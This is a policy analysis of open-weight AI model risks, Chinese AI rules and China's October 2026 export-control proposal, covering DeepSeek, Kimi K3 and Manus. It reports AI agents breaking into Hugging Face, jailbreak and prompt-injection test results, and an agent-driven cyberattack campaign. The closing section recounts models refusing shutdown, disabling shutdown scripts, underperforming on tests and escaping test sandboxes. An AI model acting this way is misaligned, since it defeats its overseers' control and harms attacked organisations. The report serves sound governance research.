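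According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The British and American institutes published their first results on K3 before the weights were available, so they could test only the model that Moonshot hosted. Their assessment therefore doesn't cover the harm K3 could do after malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried to assess for gpt-oss, a much weaker model.

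There is no agreed limit on how dangerous a retrained model may be before its developer should withhold the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal from November, finds that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models do not exist yet. It calls for a different margin of safety because the developer cannot add safeguards after release. The margin would depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope with an attack. OpenAI used its ordinary High threshold for gpt-oss and accounted for openness by testing an altered version of the model. A developer could combine the two approaches by retraining the model and then requiring the result to stay some way below High.

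### After the download

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, retraining a model with ordinary, harmless data can erode its safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapts K3 to its own records could end up with a model that refuses less than the original, and nobody at Moonshot would know. People can also remove the safeguards on purpose, which OpenAI's framework addresses only by estimating the danger before release. The Interim Measures would apply to an altered K3 if someone offered it to the public in mainland China, but they would mostly regulate what it writes.

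A licence does little to prevent such uses. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. K3's licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't otherwise restrict them, so Moonshot would have even less to enforce. The licence also excludes liability for damage, so buyers have little protection.

The freedom to alter a model is also the main reason to publish one. Outside researchers can inspect the weights, look for flaws and study safety without the developer's permission. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the collective defence argument, which holds that wider access lets more people find and fix weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because the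 more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Safeguards that stop a model from discussing an attack can hinder the people investigating it. Moonshot similarly argues that more organisations could use their own models to check old software that gets little attention from security teams.

Attackers have the same access, and they don't need to wait for a company to approve a purchase. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, report research by the security firm CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. They do not specify whether the hackers ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service. The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help a capable defender with an urgent problem, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Neither the Chinese filing tests nor OpenAI's thresholds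 measure which side gains more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) favours a mixture of open and closed development, and notes that developers currently have little incentive to disclose how they manage the risks of their open models.

If a developer finds a flaw after publication, it can repair the hosted version for everyone at once. A downloaded copy keeps the flaw unless its owner installs the new version, and an attacker would have good reason to keep the old one. Withdrawing the file doesn't help much either. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, and Chinese officials could suspend Moonshot's chatbot, block mainland users from foreign hosts and order ModelScope to remove the model. Other hosts would still have their copies and the right under the licence to pass them on. Alibaba avoided the problem in November 2026 by releasing the latest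 model in its flagship Qwen series without its weights.

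## Chinese AI used abroad: DeepSeek and Manus

A developer can reach foreign users by publishing its model's weights or by running the model for them on its own computers. The Interim Measures protect only the public "within the territory", so a Chinese company owes its foreign users none of the duties in them. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, offers the same models at home and abroad. Manus, an AI agent company that began in China and moved to Singapore, built its business on foreign users.

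### Four ways to use DeepSeek

| Way of using the model | Duties under the Interim Measures | Who can filter answers or cut off a user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, from mainland China | All, including the filing | DeepSeek |
| The same chatbot, from Italy | None towards that user | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's API, bought by a foreign company for foreign customers | None | DeepSeek and the foreign company |
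| A copy of the weights on a foreign company's cloud | None | The cloud company and its customer |

For mainland users, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the regulator enforces this. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

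An Italian user who gets a defamatory answer from the same chatbot can't use the complaint procedure that the Interim Measures guarantee. China's personal data law probably still protects what the user typed, since DeepSeek processes it in China. No safety framework covers this case either, because DeepSeek is not among the twelve companies on METR's list of those with frameworks.

### Did the versions behave differently?

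Political questions are the easiest place to look for differences between Chinese and foreign models, because Chinese rules require restrictions on political answers and other countries' rules mostly don't. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them in Chinese and GPT-4o refused none. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10%. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison cannot show that regulation caused the difference.

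In January 2025, foreign users of DeepSeek apparently saw much the same restrictions as mainland users, which suggests that China's content rules did not stop at the border in practice. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's website and app would start to display an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and suggest another topic. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this to training that made the model tend to avoid some subjects and to filters on DeepSeek's servers that checked both questions and answers. Foreign users were therefore subject to restrictions required by Chinese law but did not have its protections.

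The API had a filter too. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 prompts in Chinese to R1 on topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The API blocked four and returned a blank answer to eight. For another 72, R1 discussed the topic in its written reasoning but used none of the topic's key words in its final answer. None of this happened with twenty prompts on less sensitive subjects.

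Such a filter can obstruct non-political work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its maker's own API, six of them about Nintendo, but answered all 20 when they were sent through an intermediary, so the obstacle was in the access route, at least for Kimi. The effect was small overall, with 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models.

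Moving a model to a foreign server removes the developer's filter but not the restrictions trained into the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with official slogans but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, restricted about 13% of the same prompts. That figure doesn't measure the effect of hosting, because V3 is a different model and the prompts were chosen for R1's refusals. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about restricted topics, and its version restricted none of the 10,030.

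None of these studies put the same questions to one model in all four settings, so they can't separate the two layers precisely. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models refused the same political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. A Brazilian company that downloads such a model may never notice the restriction, since it rarely affects Brazilian subjects. The effects may also extend to code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports a link between political words in a request and flaws in the code that the raw open model wrote.

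Political caution did not make the models safer in other respects. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on.

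CAISI is not neutral, since its mandate was to compare American and "adversary" AI, and the announcement quotes the American commerce secretary on the dangers of relying on foreign models. But Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to trick. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself. Its results therefore describe roughly what a foreign cloud company gets before adding its own safeguards.

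### What foreign authorities did

Data protection authorities reacted first. On 30 January 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The companies had told it that they did not operate there and that European law did not apply to them. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the Union. Article 2 of the Chinese rule similarly depends on where the users are, so DeepSeek's service in Italy was covered by the GDPR but not by the Chinese rule.

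South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app from February to April 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without their consent. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek was transferring personal data to China without the safeguards that European law requires. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds.

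These measures were quick, and in South Korea the company changed its practices. But they concerned how users' data was handled. A company in Milan can download R1, run it on its own servers and send nothing to China, which removes the main grounds for such an order. The model would comply with malicious requests just as readily. Data protection law also gives authorities no general reason to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and it does little for people harmed by someone else's use of the model.

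In the United States, CAISI tested the model, but it cannot order a foreign developer to fix what it finds. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### The attacks of October 2026

Data protection law was of little use against the campaign that CrowdStrike described on 29 October 2026. From 17 October, a China-linked group that the company calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers among the targets.

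The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. It ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. At one Greek government body, the operator supplied an old directory file from the mail server, and the agent used keys in it to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes.

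At nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number of compromised targets at about 140, including cases where the company had only moderate confidence. Manual hackers typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, according to a CrowdStrike executive, and ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar, and the model seems mainly to have added speed and the ability to work on many targets at once.

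The published accounts don't show whether the attackers used DeepSeek's own service or downloaded weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Both DeepSeek's API and common software for running a model privately use that interface. In a separate case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker used DeepSeek through its own API. Vapor Panda could plausibly have done the same, but the Unit 42 case isn't evidence about this campaign.

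If the group used DeepSeek's service, the company could have seen the traffic and closed the accounts. It might even have had a duty to do so, because Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The duty applies wherever the victims are, so it could cover an operator in mainland China who attacked a ministry in Greece, but it would not cover DeepSeek's dealings with an operator abroad. CrowdStrike linked the group to China, but that does not establish where the operators were.

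If the group ran downloaded weights, DeepSeek had no account to close and no way to recall the copy. The attack software is also hard to recall. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

DeepSeek's models attract attackers because they are cheap to run and have "very low cyber guardrails", according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, quoted in The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*. Filing tests do not measure either of these factors. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack with the stronger Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers.

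### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus sells an agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other long tasks. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal after Beijing* (2026). Within eight months of the launch it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million.

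The company appears never to have opened Manus to the mainland public as a Chinese service. In March 2025, Beijing's city government announced that the Chinese version of Monica, the company's earlier AI assistant, had completed registration. The company announced a Chinese version of Manus, with Alibaba's Qwen team as its partner, but left the Chinese market before releasing it. Some people in China probably used the international version, since invitation codes for it were circulating there in the first weeks. Whether that made it a service to the public depends on how the rules treat invitation-only trials, which is unsettled.

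While Manus was still a Chinese company, the Interim Measures covered Monica's Chinese version but probably not the more powerful agent. Manus had not trained its own large model. Its chief scientist said at the launch that it ran on Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic's framework therefore covered one of the underlying models, but not the instructions and tools that turned it into an agent. Manus was in the position of a downstream provider, like the retailer in the Shanghai example, but its agent could do far more than a shopping assistant.

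After the move to Singapore, the remaining Chinese rules no longer applied, and no binding rules replaced them. Singapore has no general AI law, and its January 2026 guidance on agents is voluntary. Laws in the countries where users lived still applied to matters such as personal data.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Unlike Manus, Meta had a safety framework, but it mainly covers severe risks from Meta's own most advanced models, so it is doubtful whether it covered an agent that ran on other companies' models. If Meta had moved Manus onto one of its own models, the framework would at least have covered that model.

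China then intervened on different grounds, investigating export controls and technology transfer. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planner, ordered the companies to undo the deal, as Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026) in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.

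On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of the acquisition, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. In its note, the company attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026) but did not name the requirements.

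Being based abroad thus put Manus outside China's rules on AI services, but not beyond the government's power over Chinese technology. The government could reverse a sale between a Singapore company and an American one, but its order did not depend on whether the agent was safe to use. ChinaTalk interprets the October 2026 export proposal as writing the Manus precedent into the rules, so that moving a company abroad would no longer free it from Chinese control.

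### When a company with a framework enters a new country

Capability thresholds don't depend on where users live, so if OpenAI offered a model in Kenya for the first time, Kenyans would benefit from tests their government did not order. But OpenAI's framework gives that government no right to see the unpublished results or demand a new test.

Local law still governs what the framework leaves out. The Garante had acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, before OpenAI had a framework. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy information and age checks, and restored access about a month later. A framework would have made little difference, since none of the thresholds in the one OpenAI later adopted concerns personal data.

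A safeguard that works in English may also work less well in the new country's language. Political refusals vary by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 restricted over 99% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic. If trained refusals of weapons requests vary in the same way, a company would have to test its safeguards in the local language to know whether they work there. Classifiers could make up for weaker refusals if the company has trained them on that language.

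### Should the home country or the host country regulate?

The standard defence of the "within the territory" limit is that each country should regulate the services its own people use. This is convincing for content. If the Interim Measures applied to users everywhere, DeepSeek would have a legal duty to uphold core socialist values in its conversations with Brazilians, which few Brazilians would see as protection. Two governments could also issue contradictory orders about the same answer. A host country knows its own law on defamation or elections, is accountable to the people affected, and can act fast, as Italy did. The GDPR also starts from the user's location, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers on a similar principle.

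The defence is weaker for severe risks. Countries disagree about political speech, but hardly any want strangers to get help building a biological weapon or attacking their ministries, so there is much less for each host to decide separately. Few hosts could test for these risks anyway. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 by running it on advanced chips in the cloud. It could do so only because DeepSeek had published the weights. To assess a closed model, a small country would have to rely on the public interface or the developer's word.

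Host regulation also protects people who use a model better than people attacked with it. Greece can restrict a chatbot that Greeks use, but it cannot restrict a model that someone abroad uses to attack a Greek government body. The country where the developer works can inspect the training, question the staff and order a fix before release, but it may not want to, because a government gains little at home from protecting foreigners. In the Manus case, China used its power to keep technology from a rival.

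Adding a test for severe risks to the Chinese filing would also help DeepSeek's foreign users, who get largely the same weights. It would not cover a company like Manus that never opened its agent to the Chinese public, or one that launches abroad first. To cover them, a home country needs a rule that applies when a company develops a model or sends it abroad.

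## China's October 2026 proposal to license exports of AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a rule that would apply when a company sends an advanced model abroad. They published it as Announcement 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The catalogue belongs to trade law and is separate from the Interim Measures.

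The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft, so the new bans and licences were not yet in force. But the announcement's duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

### Banned items and licensed items

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export at all, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). The ministries have revised the lists repeatedly since 2001. They added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

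Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, counts six of the AI items as banned and 17 as licensed in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned AI items include:

- technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code
- large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and used to provide services
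- highly capable AI agents intended mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- some highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated content, if their main use is the security of China's cross-border data

The licensed items include the core technology of the most advanced language models, capable agents, large computing clusters, chip designs at 14 nanometres or finer, and AI tools that find flaws in software. To export one, a company must get a letter of intent before it negotiates seriously or signs a contract, and then obtain a licence. Companies cannot get a licence for banned items.

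A model's training data can put it on either list, even if the data never leave China. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would need a licence unless the data were lawfully public or made up at most 0.1% of the training data. In the second case, the developer would also have to meet further conditions, for instance that the model does not reproduce the important data. If officials measured the share in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a model could be trained on 30 trillion tokens, including 30 billion tokens of important data, and still qualify for the exception.

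### The registration duty

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the 40 technologies. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations that require it:

1. transferring ownership of the technology abroad
2. licensing technology held in China for use abroad
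3. a change that makes the technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, a foreign person or company
4. any other situation the ministry specifies

Companies must determine for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what price. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes registration as a filing, not an approval. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries had required registration while a list was still in draft, and suggests that they want better data before settling the final rules. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at companies that publish their models or share code with foreign branches.

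The procedure can be quick. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The account had an interest in showing that the rules do little harm, but its report is still informative because no DeepSeek model that ChinaTalk knew of was large enough to meet the draft's numerical thresholds. DeepSeek may have registered because of its models' rankings, because of a different item on the list, or to be safe.

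### The three tests for a large model

The draft would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model passes any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** it is among the world's top ten in public evaluations when the company exports it.

The core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence just to send its training code to a foreign partner.

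The Straits Times treats important data and size as parts of a single test, so a model would need a licence only if it met both criteria. The two legal analyses treat them as separate grounds, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the exceptions for important data do not lift the other controls on large models. On their reading, a model with 3 trillion parameters and no important data would still need a licence.

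The figure of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in a 2023 American executive order, and California's SB 53 also uses it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs reach only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that figure.

The size test already covers some models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The largest models from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have about a trillion or more, so these companies' next releases could well pass 2 trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. But a developer could avoid the test by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

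The rank test is the vaguest. The evaluations it relies on can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". They can come from any mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform, Chinese or foreign, and the draft names none. If two of these organisations each published a list for each of the five named qualities, there would be ten lists with 100 places in total, although the same models would fill many of them. A model of average ability could be covered because it was cheap and therefore widely used.

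### The tests applied to real models

| | Kimi K3 | A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Below the threshold | A fifth of the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Size | 2.8 trillion, above the threshold | Half the threshold | 2.4 trillion in total, about 95 billion active |
| Rank | Makes no difference | Decides the result | Matters only if officials count active parameters |
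| Result | Covered, except for what is already public | Covered only if it is in a top ten | Covered if officials count all parameters |

Kimi K3 passes the size test, but the draft excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot published the model's weights in July. Anyone abroad could keep using them. Moonshot would need a licence to export parts it has not published, such as its training code. If the rule had been in force in July, Moonshot would have had to apply for a licence before publishing the weights, because they were not yet public.

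The proposal is less clear about a case in which another Chinese company retrains K3 on its own data and sells the result to a client in Malaysia. The altered weights would not be public, unlike the originals, and the model would still have 2.8 trillion parameters. Read literally, the proposal would require the seller to get a licence, even though the client could download almost the same model for free.

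Models with about 1 trillion parameters are typical of several leading Chinese developers. Such a model falls far short of the compute and size thresholds, so whether it needs a licence depends on its usage rank, which can change. If it were ninth on a list of the most used models in November and twelfth in February, its developer would need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer in November but not in February, even though the weights and the model's abilities would be the same.

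The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion, or 4%, are active at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computing power, which Chinese developers are short of.

Activating only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token also keeps the model below the compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. If Alibaba had trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), it would have used 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With all 2.4 trillion parameters active, the same text would have taken about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

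The size test makes up for this only if officials count all of a model's parameters. ChinaTalk reads the draft that way, and "parameter count" ordinarily means the total. If the final text counted only active parameters, this Qwen model would have less than a twentieth of the required number. Kimi K3, another mixture-of-experts model, would probably fall below the threshold too.

### What counts as an export

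According to the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers on the draft, the general criterion is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Suppose the Shanghai company wants customers in Brazil for a covered model whose weights it has never published.

| How the model reaches Brazil | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An app, website or API that runs on servers in China | No export licence |
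| A lightweight version that runs on customers' phones | No export licence, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| The same service, run from the company's own data centre in Brazil | An export, but the company may get an automatic licence |
| A copy of the weights for a Brazilian bank to run itself | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Weights published for anyone to download | An export, with an automatic licence |
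| A Brazilian company buys the Shanghai company | Registration now, and probably a licence later |

A company can export a model without giving up ownership of it. If the Shanghai company let the bank run a copy, it would keep its intellectual property, but the bank would have the weights. Even if the company ran the model itself in Brazil, the weights would have left China. National Law Review warns that the exemption for online access covers the customer's use of the model but not the transfer of its weights to the foreign server that runs it.

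The ministry mentions automatic licences for a developer's "own" cloud abroad and similar cases where the risk is relatively controllable. A foreign cloud rented from another company, such as Amazon Web Services, through which Z.ai sells its models, may not qualify.

The rule would apply to the sale of a company, such as Meta's purchase of Manus, only if the company's technology were on the list. A minority investment that leaves ownership and control unchanged does not by itself require registration. The ministries have not defined who "actually controls" a technology, which matters for Chinese start-ups whose foreign investors hold their rights through contracts and offshore companies.

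### Simplified licences for open-source work

The ministry promises automatic licences and similar help when a Chinese company publishes AI technology as open source, builds its own computing centre abroad, has chips manufactured abroad, does joint research with foreign resources or takes part in setting international standards. It says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. It also promises extra help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that build up the members' AI capacity. The ministry has not yet published the procedures or the conditions for qualifying.

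None of this applies to banned items. A developer could publish a 3-trillion-parameter model with an automatic licence, but not if it had trained the model on core data. The draft no longer covers a model's weights once they are public, so ChinaTalk expects some companies to bring forward the release of models that would exceed the thresholds.

### How developers have responded

Several Chinese developers have recently made their models less useful for cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, also have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

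Ding and Anderson link these changes to the export proposal because of their timing, but quote no company that gives the proposal as its reason. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, instead warned that models would soon be able to do real harm. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model in August, two months before the draft.

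Moonshot had to decide on the filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data before or during training, so it probably did so before 16 October. The decision could still be connected to the proposal, because officials had consulted leading companies in advance and Moonshot may have known about it. Lawyers quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) compared the published text with a first draft from several months earlier and found that the ministries had adopted some of the companies' suggestions.

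The proposal gives developers a fairly good reason to reduce their models' cyber abilities. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code, and officials might apply the ban to a general model that is very good at this. Such a model could not get an automatic licence, so a developer that wanted to publish its weights would be safer if the model were bad at hacking. But the ministry's explanations leave unclear whether the ban can cover a general model.

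The link to Alibaba's decision is weaker. The draft offers an easy route for publishing weights, and DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly used the registration procedure to publish theirs. Alibaba would avoid the licence by offering only online access, but it also has a commercial motive, since customers who can't download the full model have to pay someone for access to it. CrowdStrike's report on attacks that used a DeepSeek model came out in late October, and in early November China's economic planner said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. The evidence does not show which of these pressures mattered most.

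### Safety or protection of technology?

The ministry's stated purpose is to keep AI "safe and controllable". It warns that AI that generates malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies or government systems, and that non-state actors might acquire it. The ban on exporting this technology and the licence requirement for tools that find software flaws fit that purpose well.

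The tests for large models make little sense as a way to prevent harm, but they are a reasonable way to keep valuable technology under control. None of them measures whether a model is dangerous, as the capability thresholds in safety frameworks are meant to do. The ranking test counts safety as a quality that can put a model in the top ten. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model was among the safest in the world, while a careless developer with a slightly smaller and less popular model would not need one.

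The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A rule to protect China's technological lead would have no reason to cover outdated models. But a model that can help with an attack can still do harm after better models appear, although defenders may have caught up by then.

Analysts mostly see strategic motives behind the proposal. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cited national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called the proposal a response to Western restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The United States has used similar measures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two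 of the company's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions.

ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models and chips are mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data and cyber abilities are mainly about state security. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the two aims. In a 2020 speech, he described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. The ministry's stated purpose could therefore be sincere and still cover more than the dangers that concern safety researchers.

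Neither aim readily explains why open-source releases would get an easy route. Publishing weights gives the technology to foreign competitors and attackers. Yet a company that publishes its model would get a licence almost automatically, while one that sells a copy to a single Brazilian bank would face the full procedure. The most plausible explanation is industrial policy, because free models have brought Chinese companies users and trust abroad. An almost immediate licence would leave officials no time for tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before it published the weights.

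### The six situations under the proposal

If the government adopts the draft as it stands, the Shanghai company's position would change in some of the six situations but not others.

1. **Training and testing.** Nothing changes while the model stays in China. The draft uses training compute and data to identify models, but it sets no rules for how a company trains or tests them.
2. **Internal use.** This also remains uncovered within China. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would involve no export, because the agents would attack foreign servers while the weights stayed in the laboratory. The company might need a licence to send the weights to a branch abroad.
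3. **A public chatbot in mainland China.** The Interim Measures still apply, and the export rule adds nothing.
4. **The chatbot in Brazil.** If it runs on servers in China, the Brazilian service still falls outside both sets of Chinese rules. If the company moves a covered model to servers in Brazil, it needs a licence, but Brazilian users gain no right to complain and no assurance that anyone has tested the model.
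5. **Published weights.** The first publication of a covered model would need an automatic licence. Smaller models outside the top ten would normally need none, and the draft would do nothing about the copies afterwards.
6. **A developer without a framework.** The export rule would apply whether or not the developer had made any promises, so it would cover Moonshot as well as the hypothetical Shanghai company. It would still leave such a developer free to train a dangerous model and use it inside China without a test for severe risks.

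## China's guidance for the research stage: the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Neither the export proposal nor Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers research that stays inside a Chinese company, but other Chinese documents address it. The broadest is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published on 14 September 2026. It is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

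| Instrument | Covers work before release? | Binding? | On whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Yes | No | Addressed to developers, service providers and users |
| AI ethics review measures (March 2026) | Probably, since they apply to AI activities | Yes | Organisations that carry out those activities |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (January 2026) | In general terms | Yes | The state |
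| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Unclear | Not by itself | Developers of agents |
| Mandatory standard for agents | Depends on the text, still in draft | It would be | Not settled |
| Standards "from development to deployment" (announced November 2026) | That is the stated aim | Not settled | Not settled |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (July 2025) | Yes | No | Any developer that adopts it |
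| Industry safety commitments (December 2024, updated July 2025) | In part | No legal force | 17 companies, and five more that signed the update |

### What Framework 3.0 covers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the third edition in three years. It divides risks into those inherent in models, data and computing facilities; those that arise when people apply AI; and wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. It then lists technical and administrative countermeasures.

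The passages on loss of control have become more concrete with each edition. The 2024 text said only that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Standard, and the 2025 text added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. The new edition describes what models have reportedly already done. Some refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. TC260 also mentions models that broke out of an isolated test into real outside systems to raise their scores, which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July.

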